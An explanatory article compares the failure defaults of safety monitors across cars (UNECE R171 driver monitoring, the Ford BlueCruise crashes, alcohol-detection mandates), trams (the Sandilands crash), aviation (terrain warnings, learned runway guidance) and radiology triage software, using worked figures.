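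UNECE requires the system to detect electrical and non-electrical failures that affect safety, including blocked or misaligned sensors. The system must then end the assistance safely, reducing it gradually where possible, and inform the driver. The loss of assistance must be controllable given the driver's reaction time.

A sleeping driver cannot react in time. The regulation provides for unresponsive drivers, but the car applies that provision only after a series of warnings, which starts when the system detects that the driver is disengaged. If the monitor fails while the driver is asleep, neither this provision nor one that relies on the driver's reaction time quite fits, and the outcome depends on the manufacturer's own safety concept.

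The manufacturer can handle this well within the regulation, which lets the warnings start at any stage. The software could respond to a lost camera by going straight to the most urgent warning, an instruction to take over the steering immediately. Suppose it treats the camera as lost after three seconds without a valid result, gives that warning, and begins to stop the car ten seconds later if the driver hasn't responded. At 130 km/h, the car would travel about 470 metres between the failure and the start of braking. An awake driver in very dark glasses would get the same warning, which is a nuisance, but could respond by steering.

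### The 18-second limit

With a working monitor, the original version of the regulation sets these latest times for a driver who looks away and doesn't look back:

| Time since he looked away | What the car must do by then | Distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | Ask him to look at the road | 181 m |
| 8 s | Ask more insistently, with sound or vibration | 289 m |
| 13 s | Tell him to take over the steering | 469 m |
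| 18 s | Begin the driver-unavailability response | 650 m |

The last limit comes from a rule that the response must begin within ten seconds of the first escalated warning, so the total is 5 + 3 + 10 = 18 seconds. The car is still moving at full speed then, and if it brakes at 3 metres per second squared, an invented figure, it needs another 12 seconds and 217 metres to stop.

These are upper limits, so a manufacturer may act sooner. They are still generous compared with the EU's distraction warning, which normally has to come after 3.5 seconds of looking down at such speeds.

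The time limits for hands off the wheel are longer. The car must ask for hands on the wheel after five seconds, escalate within ten more, and begin the unavailability response within another ten, so the car could travel for 25 seconds and about 900 metres before that response begins. It may delay the first request by up to five seconds if it can confirm that the driver isn't looking away. A stale "eyes on the road" reading could therefore add 181 metres. If the camera has failed and the driver has dozed off with a hand resting on the wheel, the hand sensor may never detect a problem.

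Closed eyes are also a weak point in the UNECE wording. It defines visual disengagement as gaze or head posture directed away from the areas that matter for driving, and head posture may substitute when the system can't determine the gaze. Under a literal reading, a driver asleep with his head upright and facing forward might count as engaged. Another paragraph calls for extra checks, such as drowsiness detection, when a driver has made no input for a long time, but it sets no time limit.

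The driver-unavailability response is a controlled stop. The regulation relies for details on the risk mitigation function in UN Regulation 79, on steering equipment. A car that can start a lane change itself, or after the driver confirms it, must also be able to move to a slower lane or the hard shoulder during a stop on a motorway, where that is safe. Cars with simpler systems may stop in their current lane. If the response begins more than once, the manufacturer must have a way to keep the assistance off until the car is next started.

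The monitor can trigger a stop here, which requires much stronger evidence than sounding a chime. A driver's failure to respond to the warnings provides that evidence. If the monitor wrongly classifies an alert driver as disengaged, the warnings will irritate him for several seconds, but he can end the sequence by responding before the car brakes.

### Later versions of the regulation

The 01 and 02 series of amendments widen what the assistance may do. The original version only reserves numbered paragraphs for hands-free driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), the 02 series would cover manoeuvres that the car initiates on roads other than motorways, including while the system is not asking the driver to hold the wheel. That wording suggests that the 01 series already allowed such manoeuvres on motorways. The 02 draft also strengthens disengagement monitoring and warnings.

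GRVA, the UN working party on automated vehicles, adopted the 02 draft in January 2026 and sent it to its parent forum, WP.29, for a vote in June. Norway's representative welcomed the better driver monitoring but thought the new hands-free uses might bring assistance too close to automated driving. China's representative asked whether there was evidence that the earlier series were safe enough. The chair of the drafting group replied that each series adds uses and isn't meant to correct the one before. The chair of GRVA said the working party would welcome safety data from all delegations, which implies that it didn't yet have much.

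Norway's concern is stronger when the monitor fails. In a car that requires hands on the wheel, the hand sensor is a second check that doesn't share the camera's faults. In hands-free driving, the camera is the only continuous check. The system can restore the second check by prompting the driver to hold the wheel as soon as the camera fails, but until he responds, the software has no current evidence about him.

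The original version is also under revision. In May 2026, GRVA discussed clarifications on when a driver counts as disengaged before a manoeuvre and on the risk mitigation function (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). A British proposal, which GRVA carried into a later document, would require manufacturers to describe what the car does if the driver becomes disengaged during a manoeuvre. The original rules specify when a lane change may begin, but the driver can fall asleep or the monitor can stall during the lane change.

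### Euro NCAP's credit for intervention

Euro NCAP's 2026 rules reward emergency braking that reacts 200 milliseconds earlier when the driver is drowsy or distracted. They also reward cars that bring themselves to a controlled stop when the driver no longer responds.

The earlier reaction can matter a good deal. If a car at 110 km/h brakes at 9 metres per second squared, the extra 6.1 metres of braking reduce the impact speed of a 50 km/h crash to 33 km/h, and prevent any crash that would have happened below about 38 km/h.

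If the monitor's last result expires, the safe default is to return the braking to its ordinary timing. A result stuck at "distracted" would keep the braking more sensitive, so an attentive driver would get more needless braking and risk being hit from behind.

At the recommended limit of one false detection of an unresponsive driver per 1,000 hours, a million cars each driven for 300 hours a year would produce 300,000 false detections a year. If each one stopped a car on a motorway, the function might do more harm than good. If the car warned first and 99% of the wrongly flagged drivers responded, 3,000 needless stops a year would remain. Better warnings could reduce that number as effectively as a better detector.

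### Ford BlueCruise

In two fatal crashes in the United States, a monitor that was working normally permitted assistance to continue for an inattentive driver. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't make rules, described them in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (March 2026). Both involved a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise at night. On 24 February 2024, one hit a stationary car in San Antonio at 120 km/h and killed its driver. Eight days later, another hit a stationary car in Philadelphia at 117 km/h, in roadworks with a limit of 72 km/h, and pushed it into a second stationary car. The drivers of both stationary cars died. In each crash, neither the Ford nor its driver braked or swerved before the impact.

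BlueCruise's camera looks for distraction, which Ford defined as looking away from the road continuously for more than five seconds. Any glance at the road of at least 0.2 seconds resets the timer. In San Antonio, the monitor recorded these glances in the last five seconds:

| Where the driver looked | Duration |
|---|---|
| Central screen | 1.4 s |
| Road | 0.4 s |
| Central screen | 1.6 s |
| Road | 0.4 s |
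| Central screen | 1.0 s |
| Road | 0.2 s |

He looked at the road for one second out of five. The timer never exceeded 1.6 seconds. The monitor classified him as attentive, with medium to high confidence, and gave no alert.

A rule that adds up glances would have done better, though perhaps not in time. If a monitor warned as soon as a driver had looked away for three of the last five seconds, the recorded glances alone would have triggered it 1.6 seconds before the crash, when the car was 53 metres away. The car would have needed about 70 metres to stop, even with hard braking and no reaction time. The warning would have come sooner if the driver had been glancing at the screen this way before the recording began, which seems likely, since he was following directions to a charging station.

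UN Regulation 171 sets the same minimum of 0.2 seconds for a driver to count as looking at the road again. Unlike Ford's rule, it also requires the manufacturer to deal with repeated short glances away, for example by demanding a longer look at the road. It doesn't specify how many glances or how long, so two approved cars could respond quite differently to the San Antonio driver.

The car had twice switched from hands-free driving to the mode that requires hands on the wheel, both times about six minutes or more before the crash. Each time it showed an alert, and the driver responded within about two seconds. His responses showed that he was awake and able to steer, but not that he would still be watching the road a few minutes later. A takeover request therefore works well for detecting unresponsive drivers but poorly for detecting distracted ones.

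In Philadelphia, the driver was drunk and probably using her phone. The NTSB found that the monitor couldn't distinguish between looking at the road and looking at a phone held in front of it. The camera also couldn't detect drowsiness or impairment. Ford has a separate drowsiness warning, but it relies on variations in the driver's steering, so it stops working when BlueCruise takes over the steering, which is when a dozing driver is least likely to notice that something is wrong.

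Above 105 km/h, Ford's adaptive cruise control ignored vehicles that its sensors had never detected moving, because it might otherwise brake for signs and bridges. A distracted driver might still expect the car to brake for a stationary vehicle. Emergency braking remained available, but Ford told investigators that it wouldn't expect such a system to respond with confidence in these conditions, and drivers could switch it off and still use BlueCruise. The driver monitor was in effect the main protection against hitting a stopped car at motorway speed, and it measured only whether the driver had looked away for five continuous seconds.

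The NTSB recommended that Ford make BlueCruise detect accumulated short distractions, distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in front of it, and keep emergency braking on whenever it is in use. It asked NHTSA to require all new cars with this kind of assistance to have effective driver monitors and to record faults in them. Those records would help with stalls. In San Antonio, a module that should have recorded the assistance system's data stored nothing about the crash, and investigators couldn't establish why. Without compulsory records, they may not be able to tell whether a monitor was working.

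Ford replied that the investigation had found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise and that the company would seriously consider the recommendations (Skores, 2026, *NTSB says 'automation overreliance' contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*). The absence of a defect is not very reassuring. The monitor worked as Ford had designed it to, so a watchdog or self-check would have detected no fault.

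NHTSA is separately investigating how BlueCruise detects stationary objects. Jacobs reports that Ford told the agency the safeguards had worked as designed and that the system is safer than unassisted driving "if drivers pay attention". Ford cited over half a billion miles of use, and by late 2026 it had counted a billion hands-free miles, according to Dnistran in *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*. Those miles are hard to turn into a crash rate because Ford's data connection didn't transmit airbag deployments. The company learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a post on an owners' forum.

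Better emergency braking may also be delayed. A new US standard covers the kind of crash that happened in both cities, but in November 2026 NHTSA proposed postponing it from September 2029 to September 2031 (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*).

### Tesla Autopilot

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States after NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's checks might not be enough to keep drivers engaged. A software update made the alerts more prominent and added checks. In April 2024, after more crashes, including some in updated cars, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate.

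Tesla accounts for 2,439, or about 85%, of the incidents with such assistance systems that carmakers reported to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2025. The NTSB warns against drawing strong conclusions from this figure, since most of Tesla's reports came from cars that notified the company automatically. Ford, whose cars had no comparable way to notify it, reported a few dozen incidents.

### Should a car start when its alcohol sensor fails?

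A monitor can also control whether a car is allowed to start moving. In 2021, the US Congress ordered a safety standard for technology that passively detects an impaired driver, or one whose blood alcohol is at or above the legal limit, and prevents or limits use of the car. "Passively" means the driver doesn't have to do anything, such as blow into a tube. NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026) reports 12,429 deaths in 2023 in crashes where at least one driver was over the limit, about 30% of US road deaths.

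The law's definition covers what the car must do when it detects impairment, but not what it must do when a sensor gives no result. An engineer then has to decide whether the car should start without one.

The report's figures allow a rough comparison. Americans make about 227 billion driving trips a year, and an estimated 127 million of them, or about one in 1,800, involve a driver impaired by alcohol. Suppose every car has a sensor that fails on 0.1% of trips and is always right when it works. In the second row of the table, one impaired driver in five also deliberately covers the sensor.

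| Why the sensor fails | If the car starts | If the car refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Random faults only | 127,000 impaired trips go ahead | 227 million sober trips don't |
| Random faults, and 20% of impaired drivers cover it | 25.5 million impaired trips go ahead | 227 million sober trips don't |

If faults are only random, starting is clearly the better default. NHTSA estimates that alcohol is a causal factor in 94% of crashes with a driver over the limit. On these figures, impaired driving causes about one death for every 10,900 impaired trips, so the 127,000 trips would cause about 12 deaths a year. Refusing to start would prevent those deaths, but it would also block 19 million sober trips for each life saved. NHTSA values a life at $14.1 million, so refusing would be worthwhile only if each stranded sober driver lost less than about 73 cents. Counting injuries as well as deaths would raise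 this figure, but probably not to the cost of a taxi. Some refusals would also be dangerous, for instance for someone fleeing a fire or driving a sick child to hospital.

The result reverses if drivers deliberately block the sensor. The 25.5 million impaired trips in the second row would cause over 2,300 deaths a year, and refusing to start without a reading would be worthwhile if it cost each sober driver less than about $146. Nobody knows how many drivers would cover the sensor, and the number depends on the default, since covering it is pointless in a car that won't start without a reading.

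A car could respond differently to different failures. It could start by taking a second reading, and if that cleared 99% of random faults, the number of refused sober trips would fall from 227 million to 2.3 million. If the sensor still works but something is covering it, the car could refuse to start until the driver removes the cover. If the sensor is electrically dead, the car could start, show a failure notice, and allow perhaps ten more journeys before requiring a repair. A determined drunk driver could still get those ten journeys by cutting the wire, but hanging a cloth over the dashboard would no longer be enough.

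Wrong readings need a separate count from missing ones. A sensor that always gives a reading and is right 99.9% of the time would block about 227 million sober trips a year and nearly all of the 127 million impaired ones, so only 36% of the trips it blocked would be impaired. NHTSA estimates "millions to tens of millions" of errors at that accuracy, but 0.1% of 227 billion trips is 227 million. Its range would fit an accuracy of 99.99% better.

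Even so, the sensor might be worth having. It would prevent up to about 11,700 deaths a year, so by NHTSA's valuation the benefit would exceed the harm unless each false refusal cost more than about $725. This assumes that the sensor is far more accurate than any so far, and that every driver the car refuses stays off the road rather than borrowing an older vehicle. For the same number of refused sober trips, the sensor would save a thousand times as many lives as random faults that keep the car from starting, because it would stop most impaired drivers and the faults would stop hardly any.

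If the car detects impairment once it is moving, it can no longer prevent the drive from starting. NHTSA notes that stopping in a traffic lane could have serious unintended consequences. UN Regulation 171 handles the same difficulty with warnings and a lane change towards the hard shoulder, but a car without steering assistance can't make that lane change by itself. It could limit its speed, but a slow car with a drunk driver is also a hazard on a motorway.

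### The stalled US rule

Congress set a deadline of November 2024 for a rule and allowed an extension of up to three years. NHTSA asked for public comments in January 2024 and received more than 3,000. In February 2026, it told Congress that it had found no commercially available technology that detects alcohol impairment both accurately and passively, and it gave no date for a rule. By 24 October 2026 it had not formally proposed one, according to The Blaze's *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (2026), an opinion column that opposes the mandate.

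In January 2026, the House of Representatives voted 268 to 164 against removing the programme's funding, according to The Independent's *Federal law would stop the cars of drunk or impaired drivers*. CBT News' *Controversial kill switch mandate lives on* reports that a bill to repeal the mandate was still in committee.

Supporters of the mandate argue that every year of delay leads to more deaths. Rana Abbas Taylor, who lost five relatives to a drunk driver in 2019, told the Associated Press that when manufacturers ask for more time, she hears that more people need to die first. Dingell and Lujan call the mandate one of the best chances in a generation to save lives on the road in *Dingell Lujan Letter to NHTSA on HALT Act* (2025). After the Philadelphia crash, the NTSB repeated its call for such systems and criticised NHTSA for missing the deadline.

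Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, has objected that the law would let the government control people's cars. The law's definition of the technology doesn't require a remote connection, and even The Blaze concedes that the law creates no universal remote switch. The carmakers' trade association objected to the risk of errors instead, warning that one false positive in 10,000 trips could stop thousands of sober drivers each day. With 227 billion trips a year, that rate would produce about 62,000 false positives a day.

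Thomas Massie, the congressman who wrote the proposal to cut the funding, gives the example of a mother who swerves in a snowstorm to avoid a neighbour's pet and whose car shuts down because the system classifies her as drunk. His example applies to systems that infer impairment from the way someone drives, and much less to one that measures alcohol before the car moves. A rule could meet part of his objection by letting evidence from driving trigger only a warning, and preventing the car from starting only on the basis of a direct alcohol measurement. The sensors for that measurement aren't ready. Several states are testing breath sensors in government vehicles, but drivers still have to direct a breath at them.

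## Why do trains, aircraft and hospitals choose different defaults?

Designers of trains, aircraft and hospital software choose different defaults mainly because their systems differ in whether the machine can reach a safe physical state by itself, how much harm a needless intervention does, and whether a trained human has another source of the same information. Even for a car, the first factor depends on the situation. A car can stay in the driveway if its alcohol sensor fails there, but it has to keep steering for a while if it loses its driver monitor at 130 km/h.

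Drowsiness monitors are unusual because, if one fails, a driver who is falling asleep has only their own unreliable sense of how sleepy they are. A pilot who loses a landing display in daylight can look out of the window, and a radiologist whose software crashes still has the scans.

### Devices that stop the train

A train driver doesn't steer, and signals keep other trains from running into a stopped one. The brakes can therefore stop the train safely even if nobody is awake in the cab, so railways can have a train stop when its driver doesn't respond.

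The simplest device of this kind is the driver safety device, or dead man's handle. The driver holds down a handle or pedal, and the train brakes if he lets go. A vigilance device also requires him to move a control or press a button now and then, which restarts a timer. In an illustrative sequence, a light might come on after 60 seconds without any action, a buzzer a few seconds later, and the brakes a few seconds after that. If the brake valve needs current to stay closed, a power failure in the device also stops the train.

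A needless stop usually delays passengers by a few minutes. It can also be dangerous, since a burning train should leave a tunnel before it stops, and hard braking can throw standing passengers to the floor. Trams are a harder case than trains because many of them share streets with cars, and their drivers mostly rely on what they see ahead rather than on signals.

### What the handle missed at Sandilands

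Early on 9 November 2016, a tram with 69 passengers came out of a tunnel in Croydon, south London, at 78 km/h. The curve ahead had a limit of 20 km/h. The driver braked too late, and the tram entered the curve at 73 km/h and overturned, killing seven people. It would have stayed upright at any speed up to 49 km/h.

Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) concluded in *Overturning of a tram at Sandilands junction, Croydon* (2017) that the driver most likely lost awareness of the driving task for a short time, possibly in a microsleep. He had driven round that curve at least 693 times in under two years. He had needed to do almost nothing for about 49 seconds before reaching it.

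The tram had a driver safety device that would sound an alarm for four seconds and then brake the tram if the driver stopped pressing down on the controller. The device passed its tests after the crash, so he must have kept pressing. This takes little effort. A maintenance instruction introduced after the crash sets the required force at 5.5 to 8.5 newtons, roughly the weight of 560 to 870 grams, and a resting arm weighs several times as much.

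Other drivers have defeated such devices without meaning to. In 2013, a train overturned on a curve in the Bronx after its driver reportedly fell asleep. Its safety device also worked when investigators tested it. At Waterfall in Australia in 2003, the weight of the driver's legs held the pedal down after a probable heart attack. Victorian Government (2023) describes a Melbourne tram that entered an intersection with nobody controlling it, probably because the driver had a microsleep. In Manchester in 2019, a tram passed a stop signal and entered the path of another tram, whose driver stopped. RAIB (2020) found that the safety device hadn't detected the first driver's loss of awareness.

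A vigilance device might not have prevented the Croydon crash either. With a 60-second timer, it might not have sounded at all during the 49 seconds. Even if the driver had let go of the controller as the tram left the tunnel, the tram would have travelled 87 metres during the four-second alarm, and the curve began less than 100 metres from the tunnel exit. Stopping would have been a safe default only if something had triggered it inside the tunnel.

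### A monitor that warns and a speed limit that brakes

In October 2017, the Croydon tramway fitted its trams with Guardian, a camera system from Seeing Machines, which also made the monitors the Australian truck fleet used. When Guardian detects closed eyes or inattention, it sounds an alarm and then shakes the seat, but it doesn't brake the tram.

RAIB had recommended that tramways look for a system that detects inattention and responds automatically, with an alarm, the brakes or both. Stewart (2020), writing for Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), gives the operators' reasons for leaving out the brakes. Seeing Machines advised against connecting Guardian to them. Guardian has no safety integrity level, the railway counterpart of a car's ASIL, so the operators thought nobody could certify a braking system that depended on it. In a city centre, a careful driver may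 also look away from the track ahead for some time to watch a junction or a crowd, and the monitor can't reliably tell this from inattention.

The harm from needless braking was a large part of the argument. Hazard braking, the hardest kind, caused more passenger harm on this network than anything else. Between April 2018 and February 2019, Guardian recorded 382 fatigue events. If it had braked each time, the network would have had more than one extra emergency stop a day, not counting false alarms.

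A separate system, Physical Prevention of Overspeed, does brake. It covers 13 high-risk places, where a beacon on the track lets the tram compare its speed with the limit. If the tram exceeds the limit by more than 5 km/h or 10%, whichever is greater, the system interrupts the tram's safety circuit, which fully applies the service brakes. For a limit of 20 km/h, the threshold is 25 km/h, well below the speed at which a tram overturns.

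Speed is much easier to measure than alertness, and measuring it catches dangers unrelated to sleep. Nine days before the crash, another driver had taken the same curve at over 45 km/h because he had mistaken where he was in the tunnel. He was awake, so an eye-closure monitor would probably not have sounded, but the speed protection would have braked his tram.

The operator's risk estimates also help explain why the brakes work automatically only at certain places. The operator estimates that a tram will overturn about once in 125 years, with harm equivalent to about 12 deaths. Averaged per year, that is more harm than all the collisions with vehicles on street sections cause together, though there are about 11 of those a year. But overturning accounts for only about 9% of the total estimated harm. Most of the rest comes from collisions with vehicles and pedestrians. Many of these happen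 at legal speeds, where the tram still depends on an attentive driver and on Guardian's warnings.

The evidence that this arrangement works is encouraging but limited. Recorded fatigue events fell from 382 in eleven months to 167 in a later ten-month period, a drop of about half in the monthly rate, and the operator reports 52% less hazard braking due to driver error. But there was no comparison group, and the operator had also used Guardian's data to redesign drivers' shifts, so the alarms may explain only part of the improvement. The operator also reports that no safety incident has followed a Guardian alert, but this is weak evidence because it leaves out every case in which Guardian should have sounded and didn't.

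If Guardian stalls, the tram loses its warnings but keeps its speed protection. The speed protection can also fail. A broken wire in the safety circuit should stop the tram, but a dead beacon presumably leaves the tram with no limit to compare its speed with, so the operator needs to check the beacons separately. ORR later reported that every UK tram network had either fitted equipment to control speed and monitor driver vigilance or given a dated plan to do so.

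### Terrain warnings

An aircraft in flight can't stop, so switching a system off is safe only if the crew or another system can keep flying the aircraft. A terrain warning system compares the aircraft's position and path with a map of the ground and warns the crew to pull up if the aircraft is heading for the ground. In most airliners, the pilots then fly the manoeuvre themselves.

An aircraft's terrain warning system tests itself before and during the flight. When it detects a fault, a message such as "TERR INOP" appears in the cockpit. Many aircraft have a separate message for the older part of the system, which uses a radio altimeter to measure height above the ground, so the crew can tell whether they have lost only the map-based warnings or all of them. The crew continues the flight using charts, published minimum altitudes and help from air traffic control. Airline rules limit how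 long the aircraft may keep flying without a repair.

Aviation engineers rate the severity of failures as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. A minor failure might slightly increase the crew's workload. Under TSO-C151, the US standard for terrain warning equipment, losing the warning function is a minor failure, but an unannounced loss or misleading terrain information is a major one.

When a terrain display announces that it has stopped working, pilots know to look elsewhere. If it shows a wrong map, they may believe a valley is clear, and they have little reason to check the charts while the display looks normal. The harm there comes from following the system, whereas a drowsiness monitor's most dangerous error is failing to warn, which looks the same as an unannounced failure.

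### Learned landing guidance for a pilot

*Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes a learned guidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) studied with the Swiss company Daedalean. A camera under the wing of a small aircraft films the view ahead. The software finds and tracks the runway and crops the image to it. A neural network then estimates the runway's shape in the image. Ordinary geometry converts this into the aircraft's position, using the runway's real width from a database, and a filter smooths the result. The pilot sees how far the aircraft is from the correct descent path and from the runway's centreline.

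The system is meant for use in clear daylight, between 2 and 0.3 nautical miles (3.7 and 0.6 km) from a paved runway. If it can no longer detect the runway, it extrapolates the position for a short time and then stops guidance. This is the same principle as letting a stale drowsiness estimate expire. Another check withdraws guidance when the estimates become too uncertain, and the software can signal that the landing should be abandoned.

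Balduzzi and colleagues rate an announced loss of guidance as minor, because the pilot can land by eye with slightly more work. They also rate an unannounced loss of runway detection as minor, because the crew will notice it as soon as they try to use the system. A driver has no similar chance to notice that a drowsiness monitor has failed, because he never consults it.

Both ratings assume good weather. In fog, the pilot would have no view of the runway to fall back on, so the same software crash would be far more serious. Even in good weather, the pilot may have little other information, because the design assumes runways without radio landing guidance or the coloured lights that show pilots whether they are too high or too low. A half-degree error in the display can put the aircraft 16 metres too low at one nautical mile from the aiming point, and many pilots wouldn't see that by eye.

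Balduzzi and colleagues analyzed two failures more closely, tracing the combinations of faults that could cause them. One was a complete loss of guidance and the other was wrong guidance during landing, both without any indication to the pilot.

Balduzzi and colleagues tested the system in Florida in March 2021, on eighteen approaches over two flights, with FAA staff on board. The tests included one airport absent from the network's training data, some aggressive manoeuvres and a landing as darkness fell. They report that the system performed well and that they understood its failures. But they had switched off the part that detects unfamiliar images because it was unfinished. The flights therefore give some evidence of how well the guidance works, but very little about whether the system would stop giving it when it should.

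### When the same kind of network steers

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), written by a GE team for the FAA, analyses what happens when a learned runway system controls the aircraft. Its example is a hypothetical system that keeps the aircraft's nose pointed along the runway after touchdown. Three cameras each feed their own neural network, and the flight management computer combines the networks' outputs and sends steering commands to the autopilot.

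Paul and colleagues rate both the loss of steering data and misleading steering data as catastrophic, whether or not a pilot is there to override the autopilot. The system therefore needs the highest design assurance level, A.

Each network has a common safeguard, a filter that rejects images too different from its training data, so that an unfamiliar image produces no output instead of a wrong one. This works well in Daedalean's advisory system, where missing output is a minor failure as long as the system announces it. In a system that steers, missing output can be catastrophic too. The filter still helps if it rejects images from only one of the three cameras, but if glare or darkness affects all three, the aircraft has no steering data.

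Comparing the three answers has a similar limit, because it would not detect three networks that give the same wrong position. Under one proposed requirement, the flight management computer must announce a failure only when all three disagree for ten cycles in a row. Darkness could plausibly cause errors in all three at once, since the example network, trained on flight simulator images, had a mean squared error four to six times as high at night as in the other conditions. In an aircraft with no pilot, an announcement is useless unless another system can take over the steering.

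### EASA's levels

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI systems by how they share work with people. EASA distinguishes four levels:

| Level | What the AI does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Collects and analyses information, with no link to decisions | Doesn't deal with it directly |
| 1 | Augments and assists the human | Decides, with its help |
| 2 | Works in a team with the human, and may decide automatically | Oversees it |
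| 3 | Runs with advanced automation | Is remote or absent |

Balduzzi and colleagues place their advisory display at Level 1 and its use in an autonomous aircraft at Levels 2 to 3. In EASA's guidance for Levels 1 and 2, systems start to make decisions by themselves, under human oversight, at Level 2. EASA's draft third edition extends the guidance to Level 3.

The levels don't measure how dangerous a failure is. A terrain warning and Daedalean's display would both fit Level 1, although a pilot may follow the display continuously and hear a terrain warning only a few times in a career. For Paul and colleagues, moving from Level 2 to Level 3 didn't change the severity, which was catastrophic in both versions. Once the level is known, a designer still has to ask what happens when the output stops and what happens when it is wrong.

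These levels are also only partly in regulation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (November 2025) reported that EASA had opened a three-month consultation on its first regulatory proposal for AI. According to Unmanned Airspace, the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2, and EASA planned a second one for 2026 to apply the general framework to particular parts of aviation.

### Software that reorders a radiologist's list

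Radiology triage software checks each new scan for signs of a problem, such as bleeding in the brain. If it finds any, it alerts a doctor or moves the scan up the list. It doesn't move anything physical, and the radiologist still reads every scan.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) created a category for such software in February 2018 and added it to the federal regulations two years later (FDA, 2020). The category is in class II, the middle of three risk classes. Its definition, which Innolitics reproduces, in effect describes the safe default. The software works alongside the standard of care, which "remains the default option for all cases". It may not remove a scan from the reading list or direct the radiologist's attention to a specific part of the original image.

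If the software crashes, the hospital therefore goes back to its ordinary order. A simple model of one radiologist shows what patients lose. It assumes that scans arrive at random, reading times vary randomly, and the radiologist finishes one scan before starting another. The average waits are then

$$W_{\text{flagged}} = \frac{\rho S}{1-\rho_f} \qquad\qquad W_{\text{other}} = \frac{\rho S}{(1-\rho_f)(1-\rho)}$$

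where $S$ is the average reading time, $\rho$ is the share of the time that the radiologist is busy, and $\rho_f$ is the share spent on flagged scans. Without the software, everyone waits $\rho S/(1-\rho)$.

Suppose a scan takes 10 minutes to read, 10% of scans show bleeding, and the software flags 90% of those and 5% of the others. The waits, in minutes, are:

| Situation | Bleeding, flagged | Bleeding, missed | Average with bleeding |
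|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 90% busy, software working | 10 | 102 | 19 |
| Radiologist 90% busy, software stopped | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Radiologist 95% busy, software working | 11 | 218 | 32 |
| Radiologist 95% busy, software stopped | 190 | 190 | 190 |

The software greatly helps most patients with bleeding. The one in ten whose bleeding it misses wait 12 minutes longer than they would without it, because flagged scans, including false alarms, go ahead of theirs. They would be better off if the software had crashed, even though it only moves flagged scans up the queue.

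The last two rows show that the ordinary order can become a worse default after the hospital installs the software. If the hospital takes on about 6% more scans, flagged patients hardly notice, because their wait rises only from 10 minutes to 11. But when the software stops, everyone waits over three hours, twice as long as in a stoppage before the extra work. A radiologist who used to pick out urgent cases from the referring doctors' notes may also have lost the habit.

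A software crash should be fairly easy to notice here. In the first row, the radiologist reads 5.4 scans an hour and the software flags about 0.7 of them. Working software would go four hours without a flag only 5% of the time, so an automatic alarm after a few hours without one would catch most complete failures. Detection would take much longer in a car, where a good drowsiness monitor can stay silent for months. A partial failure would be harder to spot, as the Boston hospital found when its reminders failed for only some patients.

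Before the FDA allows such software on the market, the manufacturer must show how accurate the algorithm is and whether triage works, for instance by getting the designated clinicians to review urgent scans sooner. FindLaw's *Radiological computer aided triage and notification software* (2025) lists these tests, whose results must include statistical uncertainty and be broken down by confounders such as disease stage and scanner type. The FDA's product database also marks this category as ineligible for summary malfunction reports, so manufacturers must file a separate report for each reportable malfunction.

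The time saved at one hospital may not apply to another. In the model, the software cuts the wait for a flagged scan by 80 minutes when the radiologist is busy 90% of the time, but by only 5 minutes, from 10 to 5, when the radiologist is busy 50% of the time. A trial of the same algorithm would therefore show a much larger time saving in an overloaded department than in a quiet one. Shorter waits also don't prove that more patients recover, because recovery depends on what doctors do with the extra time and whether the patient was already receiving treatment.

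### The defaults compared

A driver monitor that only warns has the same default as triage software, because work continues as usual without it. But a radiologist will eventually read a scan that the software missed, whereas nobody checks the driver again if the monitor misses signs of drowsiness. Croydon's tram network addressed this by adding automatic braking that depends on speed, which gives a drowsy driver some protection even when the camera fails. Emergency braking gives car drivers similar partial protection.

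| System | Role | Default on failure | Who is told | Remaining hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car driver monitor that only warns | Advisory | No warnings, and the driver carries on | The driver, if the car detects the fault | He takes silence as a sign that he is alert |
| Dead man's handle | Actuating | Brakes when the force disappears | The driver, by an alarm; maintenance staff find a handle that is too light | A sleeping driver can hold it down |
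| Croydon's fatigue monitor | Advisory | No warnings, and the tram runs on | The driver and control room should be | Collisions at legal speeds |
| Croydon's speed protection | Actuating | A broken circuit should brake the tram, but a dead beacon may not | Maintenance staff should be | Overspeeding where the protection has failed or was never fitted |
| Terrain warning | Advisory | No warnings, and the crew fly on | The crew, by a cockpit message | A misleading map or an unannounced loss |
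| Daedalean's landing display | Advisory | Guidance disappears, and the pilot lands by eye or abandons the landing | The pilot | Wrong guidance that looks normal |
| GE's hypothetical runway steering | Actuating | No safe default without another system or a quick takeover | The crew, if there is one | All three networks wrong in the same way |
| Radiology triage | Advisory, though the list order strongly influences what gets read next | Ordinary reading order | Radiologists and technical staff should be | Missed urgent scans wait longer, and the backlog may have grown |
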